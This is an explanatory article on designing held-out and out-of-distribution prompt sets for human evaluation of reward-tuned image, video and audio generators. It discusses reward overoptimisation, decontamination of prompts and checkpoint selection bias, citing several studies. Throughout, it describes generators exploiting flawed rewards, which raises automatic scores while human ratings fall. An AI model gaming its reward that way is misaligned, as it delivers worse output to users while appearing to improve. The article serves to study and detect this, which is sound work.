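# Held-out and out-of-distribution prompt sets for human evaluation of reward-tuned image, video and audio generators

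## Reward-tuned generators and how people judge them

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps, guided by the prompt. The noise depends on a random seed, so one prompt can yield many different pictures, some much better than others. Video, music and speech generators also work from prompts, and most of what follows applies to them too.

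A generator first learns to imitate a very large collection of captioned pictures, which is not quite the same as learning to give people what they ask for. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists familiar complaints, including wrong numbers of objects, distorted limbs and unattractive styles. Developers therefore often add a second training stage, which changes the generator's weights so that its outputs earn a higher automatic score, called the reward. The generator is called the base model before this stage and the reward-tuned model after it. The prompts that developers use in this stage are the tuning prompts.

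### Where the reward comes from

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a score that approximates human judgement. To build one, researchers show annotators two images for the same prompt and ask which is better. The prompts, images and choices make up the preference data. Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, as *OneReward* (2025) explains. This formula from 1952 turns score differences into probabilities. If image A scores d points more than image B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only score differences between outputs for the same prompt, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning.

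Three reward models appear often in this literature. ImageReward fine-tunes BLIP, a model of images and text, on 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, which fine-tunes CLIP, a model that maps texts and images to vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. Users of a web app supplied its preference data by choosing between two images or marking a tie. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, which fine-tunes CLIP on 798,090 choices by hired annotators. PickScore and HPSv2 both score an image by multiplying the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector by a constant.

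These models predict ordinary choices fairly well. On its own test set, HPSv2 agreed with people on 83.3% of pairs, while one person's choice matched another's 78.1% of the time. But average agreement can hide particular weaknesses. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often ranked the prettier image higher than unadapted CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) assembled 202 pairs of images in which only one had a visible defect, such as a warped object. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward did better, at 68% with ties counted as half. Hong and colleagues built this set to motivate a new reward of their own, so the exact figures deserve some discount, but they suggest that HPS is poor at detecting visible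 defects.

Other rewards don't use a model of human taste. For the prompt "a photo of two trains", an object detector can check that the image contains two trains. For a prompt that asks for a sign with certain words, text-recognition software can read the sign and compare the letters. These rule-based rewards are easy to check but very narrow. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows an image whose lettering is slanted but correct to a human reader, and the text-recognition reward gave it 0.50 out of 1. Rewards from multimodal language models fall between rule-based rewards and models of human taste. They take an image and a prompt and estimate whether the two match.

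### How tuning uses a reward

Policy-gradient methods, such as DDPO and Flow-GRPO, generate a batch of images, score them, and adjust the weights to make the denoising steps behind the high-scoring images more probable. They use only the score itself, so any reward will work, including one from an object detector. Backpropagation requires a differentiable reward, meaning that one can calculate how a tiny change in the image would change the score. It carries that calculation back through the generator and changes the weights directly. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues proposed alongside ImageReward, works this way. Other methods generate many images, keep or upweight the high scorers, and train the generator on those. Many methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, and the size of that penalty determines how far tuning can move the model from it. Best-of-N selection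 uses the reward without changing the base model's weights. It generates N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

Rewards help when used in moderation. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select from many candidate images, raters preferred the selected image to the plain generator's output 71.4% of the time. Xu and colleagues' ReFL model beat its base model in 58.8% of human comparisons on prompts from real users.

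### When the reward rises and the human rating falls

Tuning causes problems when it goes on too long or the reward matches human judgement poorly. For a prompt x, let the reward change ΔR(x) be the average reward of the tuned model's outputs minus that of the base model's outputs. Let the human-rating change ΔH(x) be the same difference in average human rating. Overoptimisation, which many authors call reward hacking, is tuning that keeps raising ΔR while ΔH stalls or falls.

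In an invented example, the prompt is "a bakery window with a sign reading FRESH BREAD", the reward is a text-recognition score from 0 to 1, and people rate each image from 1 to 5.

| Model | Reward | Human rating | ΔR | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 3.5 | – | – |
| Tuned briefly | 0.80 | 3.8 | +0.20 | +0.3 |
| Tuned for longer | 0.95 | 2.9 | +0.35 | −0.6 |

Brief tuning fixes the spelling and raises the human rating. Longer tuning makes the letters so large that the software can hardly misread them, but the sign now hides the bakery. Anyone who looked only at the reward would pick the last row. The reward and the human rating are on unrelated scales, so the direction of each change matters, not whether 0.35 is larger than 0.6. Overoptimisation begins before ΔH turns negative. If the last human rating had been 3.6, the longer-tuned model would still have beaten the base model,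 even though the extra tuning had done harm.

A decent reward can break down as tuning continues. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, calls the difference between the true objective and the reward the proxy gap. Early in tuning, a higher reward tends to go with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the generator towards kinds of output that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where the score depends on superficial features that previously only accompanied quality. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the tuning reward and a second score, PickScore, rose together at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. Because PickScore is also automatic, this result is suggestive but does not replace human ratings.

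In GDRO, Wang, Chen and colleagues asked 21 people to pick a winner in each of 20 groups of four images. One image came from the base model, FLUX.1, whose text-recognition reward averaged 0.58. Two came from versions that Flow-GRPO had tuned to rewards of 0.87 and 0.95, and one came from the researchers' own method at 0.87. On general quality, the base model took 33.1% of the votes and the version at 0.95 took 8.1%. On match to the prompt, the shares were 26.7% and 9.5%. Twenty groups is a small sample, and the researchers had a competing method to promote. A four-way vote is also an awkward way to compare two models, since similar images split the vote. Still, a gap of 33 to 8 leaves little doubt that people preferred the base model's general quality to that of the version at 0.95. Perhaps more telling, the researchers' method took 33.8% of the quality votes and Flow-GRPO's version at the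 same reward of 0.87 took 17.9%, so ΔH can't be inferred from ΔR alone.

Xu and colleagues found a steeper decline with RAFT, a method that repeatedly trains the generator on its own highest-scoring images. The tuned model won 49.9% of human comparisons with the base model after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Their comparison doesn't include the reward at each round, so it doesn't show whether the reward rose as human preference fell.

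The side effects people see in such images depend on the reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes recurring styles, colours and templates under preference rewards, and missing or simplified backgrounds under rule-based ones. Hong and colleagues likewise found oversaturated colours when they tuned on HPS and bare, object-centred scenes when they tuned on an object detector. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the reward model tended to give higher scores to images with people, and the tuned generator began to add human figures that no prompt had requested.

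The damage grows as tuning goes on, so a method can look safer simply because researchers stopped tuning it sooner. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) therefore compares tuning methods at equal reward, for instance when each has reached 0.96 on a text-rendering task.

### How people compare the two models

Estimating ΔH takes a human study, and there are two common formats.

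In a side-by-side study, an annotator sees a prompt with one output from each model and picks the better one or, if the study allows it, declares a tie. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) used this format to compare a reward-tuned video generator with its base model. The researchers made three pairs of videos for each of 200 prompts, using the same seed within each pair so that both models started from the same noise. They hid which model had made which video and randomised left and right. Sixteen annotators each judged all 600 pairs, giving 9,600 judgements. The tuned model won 29.0% of them, the base model won 17.0%, and 54.0% were ties. Wins minus losses is a natural measure of ΔH in this format, and here it is +12 points (95% confidence interval +5 to +19). If ties are excluded, the same data give the tuned model a more impressive-sounding win rate of 63% (29/46), so a win rate is hard to interpret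 without knowing how ties were handled.

Studies of this kind can also be very small. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) used a single annotator, one of its own authors, who compared outputs for the first 30 prompts of the test set, once each. This might reveal a gross failure, but it cannot distinguish a general preference from one researcher's taste, and inter-rater agreement cannot be measured with only one rater.

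In the other format, absolute rating, an annotator sees one output at a time and grades it. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) uses a typical question, "How consistent is the image with the prompt?", with a five-point scale. For the benchmark of reward models in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), three annotators marked each image good or bad, and the majority decided. With absolute ratings, ΔH is the difference between two averages. These ratings can reveal that both models are bad at a prompt, which a side-by-side choice cannot, but they miss small differences when two slightly unequal images both get a 4. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* that the wording of questions and option labels can sway annotators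 considerably, and they criticise the common habit of labelling only the two ends of a scale.

Whatever the format, researchers mostly ask annotators about fidelity and alignment. Otani and colleagues define fidelity as how much an image looks like a real photo; for a painting or a song, the equivalent is how good or real it looks or sounds. Alignment is how well the output matches its prompt. Separate questions are useful because tuning can improve one and damage the other. When Kim and colleagues used policy gradients to tune a generator on their own reward, annotators found its alignment much better and its image quality worse. With a single question about overall preference, each annotator would have had to weigh the gain against the loss.

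The prompt limits what either question can measure. GDRO includes a case where the tuning and test prompts named only objects and their attributes, such as "a photo of a wine glass and a bear". As Flow-GRPO raised the object-detection reward, the images lost detail until they were almost flat drawings. The style score fell from 3.24 for the base model to 3.09 for the most heavily tuned version, but an automatic alignment score rose from 3.30 to 3.45. The missing detail did not count against alignment because the prompts didn't specify any, and a person judging only alignment on such prompts would have had no more reason to mark the images down.

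The choice of prompts can change the result of a comparison between models. Xu and colleagues tested their models on 466 prompts from real users and on 90 prompts that other researchers had designed to be difficult. After one round of RAFT, the tuned model was level with its base model on the user prompts, at 49.9%, and behind it on the difficult ones, at 42.3%. The gap may be partly noise, since the difficult set was small. But the models and the method of judging were the same in both tests, and a team that had run only the first would have reported that the tuning did no harm.

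## When a prompt counts as held out or out of distribution

"Held out" and "out of distribution" describe how a prompt relates to a training set, so neither label means much until one names the set. A held-out prompt does not occur in that set. An out-of-distribution prompt also differs in kind from the prompts that do. For example, it might ask for a different skill, be twenty times as long or use another language. Held-out prompts are easy to make, since changing one word of a training prompt is enough, but most of them are very similar to training prompts.

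### Three training sets

Three sets of data matter for a reward-tuned generator. The generator was optimised on the tuning prompts, and the developer has the full list of them. The preference data determine where the reward model's scores can be trusted. The pretraining data, the captioned pictures from which the base model learned, largely determine what it can draw.

Preference data contain images as well as prompts, so a prompt can closely resemble the data even when the tuned generator's image for it looks unlike anything the annotators saw. Rule-based rewards have no preference data, and the equivalent is the data that the detector or text-recognition software was trained on. The GenEval benchmark, for instance, uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, and developers often use these checks as a reward. Its detector recognises 80 kinds of everyday object,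 including giraffes but not crowns.

Pretraining data are the hardest of the three to check. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), describes a search for test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model. Although those data are public, the search covered only a 1% sample of the pretraining text. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on unfamiliar data, notes that studies of pretrained models frequently assume, without checking, that the test data differ from the pretraining data. The same caution applies to image generators. Nobody can be sure that a prompt such as "a snail playing chess" is new without searching the training captions.

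The sets can also overlap. In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator to raise PickScore on prompts from that reward's accompanying training split, so these prompts were probably also close to the preference data.

### What a human study can reveal in each case

The table below crosses the tuning prompts with the preference data. It leaves out the pretraining data because the base and tuned models share that data.

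| | Near the preference data | Far from the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Near the tuning prompts | Can reveal whether people like the result where the reward should work best. Cannot reveal whether gains or damage carry over to other prompts. | Can reveal whether tuning exploited an unreliable reward. Cannot reveal how far the damage spreads. |
| Far from the tuning prompts | Can reveal whether side effects of tuning reach ordinary requests. Cannot reveal reward errors that tuning exploited only on the tuning prompts. | Can reveal how the model handles requests that neither set covers. Cannot reveal why it does worse. |

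When a prompt is near both sets, a win for the tuned model is weak evidence because the conditions all favour it. A loss is serious, and can happen because long tuning produces unfamiliar images even for familiar prompts, or because the reward has a weakness that more familiar prompts would not fix. Hong and colleagues report a blind spot shared by rewards for aesthetics, human preference and image-text match.

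The worst damage is probably on prompts near the tuning set but far from the preference data. Suppose a developer tunes a generator on prompts for technical diagrams, using a reward model trained on people's choices between fantasy paintings. The reward model gives every diagram a score, and tuning raises that score whether or not it reflects the diagram's quality. A study that used only fantasy prompts could miss the damage to diagrams, but it would be a good way to find side effects, such as dragons that now appear on the stark white background of a diagram.

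Prompts far from both sets most resemble the unexpected prompts that real users write. A loss on them matters in practice, but its cause is hard to identify. The tuned model may have learned an undesirable behavior from the reward, or it may have lost a skill that the tuning prompts never required. Distinguishing between these explanations requires results from the other three cells.

### One prompt and six variants

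Nearness is a matter of degree. For example, a developer might use GenEval's detector as the reward and tune a generator on "a photo of a dog and a bench", along with thousands of prompts built the same way.

| Variant | Example | Relation to the tuning prompts | What the reward can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped | "a photo of a bench and a dog" | Same request, so not held out in any useful sense | Everything |
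| New pair of known objects | "a photo of a giraffe and a toaster" | Held out, but the same kind of prompt | Everything |
| Object the reward cannot recognise | "a photo of a dog and a crown" | Held out, with a new object in a familiar template | Only the dog |
| Free paraphrase | "one dog and one bench, pictured together" | Held out in wording only | Everything |
| 150-word description | A paragraph about the dog, the bench, the light and the street behind them | Out of distribution | Only the dog and the bench |
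| Translation | "ein Foto von einem Hund und einer Bank" | Out of distribution in language, though the request is the same | Everything |

The last column assumes that the detector checks images against a list of objects, so the wording of the prompt doesn't affect its result. PickScore takes the prompt as input, so if it were the reward, the paraphrase, the description and the translation could all move away from the preference data too.

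How new the giraffe and the toaster are depends on whether other tuning prompts mentioned them. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned a generator on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others. On those 20, its GenEval score was 0.90, compared with 0.64 for the base model. Wan and colleagues also split the 80 objects into 60 and 20, and found a rise from 0.56 to 0.77. Tuning clearly improved scores on objects missing from the tuning prompts. But the test prompts used the same template as the tuning prompts, the detector could recognise all 80 objects, and no person rated the images, so these results are weak evidence about overoptimisation.

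A developer could hardly have tuned on crowns with this reward, because the detector can't recognise them, so any improvement on crown prompts must carry over from other objects. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, includes such prompts in a larger human study, but warns that their GenEval wording may favour the tuned model.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's score even when the prompt still describes the same picture. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword GenEval prompts and scored three models on the original and reworded prompts. The base model, SD3, rose from 0.58 to 0.63. A version tuned with Flow-GRPO fell from 0.92 to 0.81, and one tuned with DiffusionNFT, another reward-tuning method, fell from 0.88 to 0.77. The researchers call the DiffusionNFT result catastrophic, which seems too strong, since both tuned models still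 beat the base model on the reworded prompts. But the Flow-GRPO version's lead over the base model shrank from 0.34 to 0.18, so about half of its gain depended on the original wording. These scores are automatic, not human ratings. Rewording of this kind also often adds detail, so some of the loss may have come from longer prompts.

The 150-word description changes the length, the structure and much of the content. Wan and colleagues tested their GenEval-tuned model on two other prompt suites, and its gains differed between them. On T2I-CompBench++, where some categories resemble GenEval's prompts, the score for spatial relations rose from 0.10 to 0.28. On DPG-Bench, which has longer and more complex prompts, the overall score hardly changed, from 77.95 to 77.86. Wan and colleagues suggest that length and complexity may be the reason. The suites also use different scoring methods, so the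 comparison is rough, and again no people rated the images.

Long prompts may also be cut off before they reach the generator. According to Bhatnagar, the evaluations of Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT cut each prompt off after 128 tokens, or pieces of words, and Bhatnagar did the same. A 150-word English description usually exceeds that limit, so a rater who read the full text would mark the image down for details the generator never received.

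If the base model saw few German captions in pretraining, both models may fail on the translated prompt, and that failure would not be evidence about tuning. Translation can also change the request. The German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a financial bank, so a dog outside a bank branch would be a fair answer.

### Why removing duplicates is not enough

Exact matching finds only verbatim copies of a tuning prompt. If the rule ignores the order of the objects, as the one Liu and colleagues used does, it also finds the swapped version. The other five variants pass. This is correct for the giraffe and the toaster, since the request is new, but wrong for the paraphrase and the translation, which describe the same picture as the tuning prompt.

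Looking for shorter stretches of shared text doesn't help much. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of language models, describes a search for any run of eight tokens that a test item shares with a training document, and acknowledges that the search will miss paraphrased and translated items. The original dog-and-bench prompt has eight words, so if each word counts as a token, the run is the whole prompt and changing one word defeats the search. A search for runs of four words would match any two prompts in this template, because they all contain "a photo of a".

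Counting shared words even makes the paraphrase look further from the original prompt than a request for different objects. The paraphrase, "one dog and one bench, pictured together", shares only three of its seven words with the original, while "a photo of a giraffe and a toaster" shares six of its eight.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often published decontamination methods miss semantic duplicates among programming problems. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They collected many such pairs from Olmo 3's training data, and no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

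Their definition is useful for image prompts because it compares tasks instead of wording. Bhatnagar compared 50 text-rendering prompts from Flow-GRPO's test set with the tuning prompts. None of the 50 appeared among the tuning prompts, but 19 asked for lettering that did, so Bhatnagar describes the set as "not fully held out". Comparing only the lettering, which is what the reward checks, would have exposed the overlap.

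A new prompt can still be an easy test if it comes from the same source as the tuning prompts. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the half the model had not seen. It stayed flat on a related benchmark of detective puzzles, though the model was close to guessing on those before fine-tuning, which weakens the contrast. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that splitting one prompt suite into a tuning half and a test half shows how well a gain will carry over to prompts from other sources.

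### Other ways to measure distance

In principle, embedding similarity compares the meanings of prompts instead of their words. A model maps each prompt to a vector, and the similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a check that starts with exact matches and shared runs of eight tokens, then looks for paraphrases among pairs with a cosine between 0.75 and 0.95.

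No single embedding-similarity threshold reliably identifies duplicates in every dataset. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that embedding search flags many false duplicates even at a high threshold. In the programming data of Spiesberger and colleagues, 60% to 85% of pairs with similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates, while for MuSR the highest similarity to any training item was only about 0.4. Image prompts can also be similar in wording but ask for different images. "A dog left of a bench" and "a dog right of a bench" ask for opposite layouts, but their vectors will probably lie close together because the prompts share a topic and nearly all their words.

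Comparing templates is a cruder method that suits GenEval-style prompts well. It replaces every object, number and colour with a blank and checks whether the same template occurs among the tuning prompts. This identifies the giraffe and the toaster as near relatives, but it also makes the paraphrase look distant. It is of little use for real users' prompts, which aren't written from templates.

Length is easy to measure, and it matters most when a longer request is also harder. Bhatnagar tested a text-rendering generator whose tuning prompts asked for at most 29 characters of lettering, and half of the 200 test prompts asked for more. Length is a poor guide for ordinary descriptions, because adding a hundred words of praise such as "stunning" and "award-winning" makes a prompt long without asking for much that is new.

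Concept frequency, the number of times a word such as "dog" or "bench" occurs in a training set, is a practical measure for pretraining data if the captions are public. But common concepts can form rare combinations. One of Bhatnagar's prompts, "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza", is unusual even though laptops, pizzas, green and pink are all common. Captions also omit much of what a picture contains, so a base model's training images may include thousands of benches that no caption mentions.

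Each measure is therefore better for finding suspicious pairs than for judging them. Human studies use few enough prompts that a person can check the pairs. For a study with 300 prompts, a program could list the five tuning prompts that share the most words with each one and the five with the most similar embeddings. That makes at most 3,000 pairs, which a person can read in a few days. A language model could sort them first, but it might miss some overlaps. The model that Spiesberger and colleagues used missed 30.4% of the pairs in which the test and training problems partly overlapped for the programming benchmark CodeForces, and 16.5% for another, MBPP.

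### Prompts on which the base model already fails

Distant prompts may be too hard to show whether tuning damaged the model. If the base model already fails on a prompt, tuning cannot make it fail any more, so a study full of such prompts might find no damage for that reason alone.

The worry is justified. Before tuning, the generator in Liu and colleagues' experiments scored 0.98 on GenEval prompts for a single object and 0.24 on prompts for the relative position of two objects. Tuning could raise the position score by up to 0.76 and lower it by at most 0.24, while it could raise the single-object score by only 0.02 and lower it by up to 0.98. A study that used only position prompts would be well suited to finding improvement but poorly suited to finding decline.

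Raters must judge the base model on the same prompts, as is usually argued, and not only when the prompts are hard. When Wang and colleagues reworded the GenEval prompts, the tuned models' scores fell by 0.11, while the base model's score rose slightly. The fall alone could mean that the new wording was harder for any generator, but the base model's rise makes that unlikely.

A base-model comparison can also reveal damage on prompts that both models fail, if raters score fidelity separately from alignment. The base model might put the dog on the wrong side of the bench but draw the dog and bench convincingly. If the tuned model makes the same mistake in a flat cartoon style, its alignment is as bad as the base model's and its fidelity is worse.

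What the comparison cannot do is make room for a decline in alignment. If both models fail on every prompt, the difference is zero whatever tuning did. A good study therefore includes prompts that the base model handles well, and counts gains and losses separately. Suppose that raters judge one image per model on each of 100 prompts:

| | Tuned model matches the prompt | Tuned model does not match |
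|---|---|---|
| Base model matches the prompt | 40 | 12 |
| Base model does not match | 20 | 28 |

Overall, the tuned model is ahead by 8 points, 60 to 52, but it failed on 12 of the 52 prompts where the base model succeeded. Some of those losses will be luck. If a base model draws a correct image 80% of the time on every prompt, a second batch of its images will fail on about 20% of the prompts where the first batch succeeded. Rating a second batch of base images shows how many losses to expect from chance.

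The base model also needs sensible settings. Wan and colleagues report that tuning raised their generator's GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.93. They measured both scores without guidance, a sampling option that strengthens the influence of the prompt. The published score for the same base model with guidance is 0.77, so the gain over that baseline would be 16 points instead of 32. In a human study, running the base model with poor settings would also exaggerate the benefits of tuning, and could make a real decline look like a tie.

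## Why results on training prompts can hide overoptimisation

The human-rating change ΔH can be positive on the tuning prompts and negative on the other prompts that users write. The tuning prompts are easy to test on, because the developer already has the list and can generate images from the base and tuned models for people to compare. A developer who tested only on these prompts would miss the drop in ratings on users' prompts and conclude that the tuning had worked.

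There are three plausible reasons why results on training prompts could hide overoptimisation. Reward models may be more accurate on requests that resemble their preference data, and tuning prompts often come from the same place. A generator uses the same weights for all prompts, so tuning also changes its images for prompts that the reward model never scored. And developers often use the tuning prompts to decide when to stop and which settings to keep, which favours versions that look good on those prompts. The evidence is uneven, though, and some of it suggests that people can see much of the damage on the tuning prompts themselves.

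### Are rewards more accurate near their own data?

TIA2, a benchmark for reward models by Kim and colleagues, allows a rough test. It has 550 prompts with 50 images each, and human labels for whether each image matches its prompt. A mixed set of 100 prompts draws on several collections, including the ones behind ImageReward and PickScore. Another 150 ask for one to six of the same object, such as "three deer", and 300 ask for two different objects, such as "a cat and a dog". The table gives each reward model's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a matching image above a non-matching one for the same prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reward model gives 1.

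| Reward model | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

ImageReward and PickScore both did slightly better on two-object prompts than on the mixed prompts, which suggests that closeness to the preference data was not decisive. ImageReward was much worse at counting, but so was CLIP, which was not trained on preference data, so counting may simply be hard for models of this kind.

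Differences within the counting set are larger. PickScore's average result across objects is about 0.87 for prompts that ask for two of something and 0.58 for prompts that ask for five. For three dogs its result was 0.86, and for five dogs it was 0.30, which is worse than guessing. These single-object results are noisier than the averages because each comes from only 50 images, few of which may show exactly five dogs. PickScore would therefore be a good guide for tuning a generator on pairs of objects but a very poor one for groups of five, even though the prompts differ by a single word.

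So it seems safer to claim only that a reward's accuracy varies a lot between kinds of request. Whether this hides damage depends on which kind the developer tunes on. If the tuning prompts ask for pairs and users ask for groups of five, results on the tuning prompts will look better than the results users get. If the developer tunes on groups of five, the reward is least reliable on the tuning prompts, and people should see the damage there first.

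Accuracy on ordinary images is also weak evidence of accuracy on images with odd defects, which tuning can make more common. HPS picked the clean image in only 53% of the 202 pairs, and some of those pairs came from very plain prompts. For "a photo of a bird above a scissors", Hong and colleagues show a defective image that HPS scored at 0.299 and a clean one that it scored at 0.280. Choosing familiar prompts would probably not have prevented this error.

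### How tuning on some prompts affects others

Each tuning update that changes a generator's response to one prompt also changes weights that the model uses for other prompts. The reward does not measure the effect on those other prompts, which could be good, bad or negligible.

Probably the best-known example of harmful side effects comes from the Flow-GRPO experiments, in which Liu and colleagues tuned the image generator SD3.5-M on GenEval-style prompts, with and without a penalty for moving away from the base model. They measured task accuracy on GenEval's own test prompts, after removing those prompts and their reordered versions from the tuning set. To look for side effects, they generated images for DrawBench, a more varied prompt set, and scored them with five automatic metrics. The aesthetic score predicts how attractive an image is, DeQA measures low-level flaws such as damaged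 texture, and the other three model human preference.

| Model | GenEval accuracy | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.63 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Tuned without the penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| Tuned with the penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |

GenEval accuracy doesn't distinguish the two tuned versions. On DrawBench, however, the version without the penalty scores below the base model on every metric, while the version with the penalty scores close to it or better. Text rendering shows the same pattern. Accuracy is 0.93 without the penalty and 0.92 with it, but without the penalty all five DrawBench metrics fall below the base model. With it, only the aesthetic score and DeQA do, and only slightly.

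The GenEval test prompts were held out from the tuning prompts, so removing duplicates did nothing to expose the problem.

Hong and colleagues' results on WISE, a set of prompts that call for general knowledge, are more mixed. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce an image of mooncakes. The researchers tuned two sizes of a generator called Janus-Pro on the same prompts, with HPS as the reward, and GPT-4o, a language model that can also read images, rated the outputs. The smaller model's overall score rose from 0.278 to 0.359. The larger model's fell from 0.469 to 0.451 because its images became less realistic (0.547 to 0.475) and matched the prompts slightly less well, even though they became more attractive (0.553 to 0.653). The whole difference may be due to the weaker base model having more to gain and less to lose.

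Liu and colleagues' result shows what can happen, but a generator tuned without a penalty won't necessarily get worse elsewhere. Wan and colleagues tuned their generator, FUDOKI, on GenEval and on PickScore without one, and report no evident reward hacking on the other metrics they calculated for DrawBench. FUDOKI generates images differently from SD3.5-M, so comparing the two results doesn't show what caused the difference.

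*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the choice of tuning method from the amount of tuning. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise an aesthetic score, using only 45 animal names as prompts. They took versions from several methods whose images had all reached a score of about 7, and showed what each version drew for new prompts such as "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park". They judged that images from the existing methods looked worse and matched the prompts less well than images from their own method, TDPO-R. Equal reward made the comparison fairer, but the evidence is a few pictures that the researchers chose and judged themselves. Automatic scores on unseen prompts also favoured TDPO-R, but the researchers collected no human ratings.

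### Did the prompts or the metrics hide the damage?

Liu and colleagues changed the prompts and the measure at the same time, so the Flow-GRPO result doesn't quite support testing on unfamiliar prompts, although people often cite it as a reason to do so.

| | GenEval prompts | DrawBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, counts, colours and positions | 0.95 for both tuned versions | No result |
| Image quality and preference | No result | Much lower without the penalty |

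GenEval's checks would give full marks to a crude drawing of four giraffes, so the images for GenEval prompts could have been as poor as those for DrawBench without lowering the 0.95 score. If they were, anyone who looked at them would have noticed the damage without needing new prompts.

This second reading seems more likely to me than the idea that GenEval images stayed good.

 The GDRO researchers, who tuned on similar prompts with Flow-GRPO, saw images for test prompts of the same kind turn into almost flat drawings. The way the penalty works points in the same direction. At each denoising step, a generator of this type predicts how to change the noisy image. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the two models' predictions:

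penalty = β · w · ‖v_tuned − v_base‖²

Here v is the prediction, w depends on the step, and β sets the penalty's strength. Tuning calculates the penalty only on the tuning prompts, yet the penalty protected image quality on DrawBench. This is weak evidence that, without the penalty, the model also drifts harmfully on the tuning prompts. It isn't proof, because limiting weight changes on one set of prompts also limits them on others.

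One comparison in the same experiments does keep the metric fixed. When Liu and colleagues tuned on PickScore without the penalty, PickScore rose by 1.69 on test prompts for that task and by 1.22 on DrawBench. With the penalty, the rises were 1.59 and 1.19. The gain was therefore about a quarter smaller on DrawBench. This is a modest loss, but PickScore was also the reward, and it may have risen on both sets through overoptimisation.

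Hong and colleagues' training curves show that some metrics can improve while others get worse. When they tuned Janus-Pro on an object detector or on a multimodal model that checks whether image and prompt match, those scores rose, while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. When they tuned it on HPS, HPS and the aesthetic score rose, while the scores for composition and match to the prompt fell. Adding HPS and the object detector together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images still looked oversaturated. Hong and colleagues don't say which prompts the curves cover, so the curves can't be used to compare results on training prompts with results on held-out ones.

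However, automatic quality metrics can miss defects. On the 202 pairs with one defective image, DeQA scored the clean image higher in 104, and the aesthetic score did so in only 84. UnifiedReward did better, at 65% with ties counted as half, close to ImageReward's result. These are four of the five metrics that Liu and colleagues used on DrawBench. A large fall, such as DeQA's from 4.07 to 2.77, probably means something went wrong. A score close to the base model's is much weaker evidence that nothing did, so testing the claim that the penalty prevents reward hacking still requires human ratings.

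A human study could have raters compare the base and tuned models on both tuning and held-out prompts, judging fidelity and alignment separately. Suppose the tuned model's wins minus losses for fidelity came to −10 points on the tuning prompts and −12 on the held-out ones. The tuning prompts would then have been enough to reveal the problem, and the earlier test would have missed it only because it didn't measure fidelity. If the results were +3 and −12, the tuning prompts would have hidden the problem. Liu and colleagues, Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did not have people rate the tuned models' images in this way, and Kim and colleagues' raters seem to have seen only tuning prompts.

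### Choosing a checkpoint on the same prompts

During tuning, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later keep one of them. If they choose the one that scores best, its score will tend to be too high, even if each measurement is fair. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and a human study measures each one's win rate with a standard error of 4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten results will on average be about 6 points too high. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other and are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are partly the same and the bias is smaller. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts, with new raters or at least new ratings, removes most of the bias.

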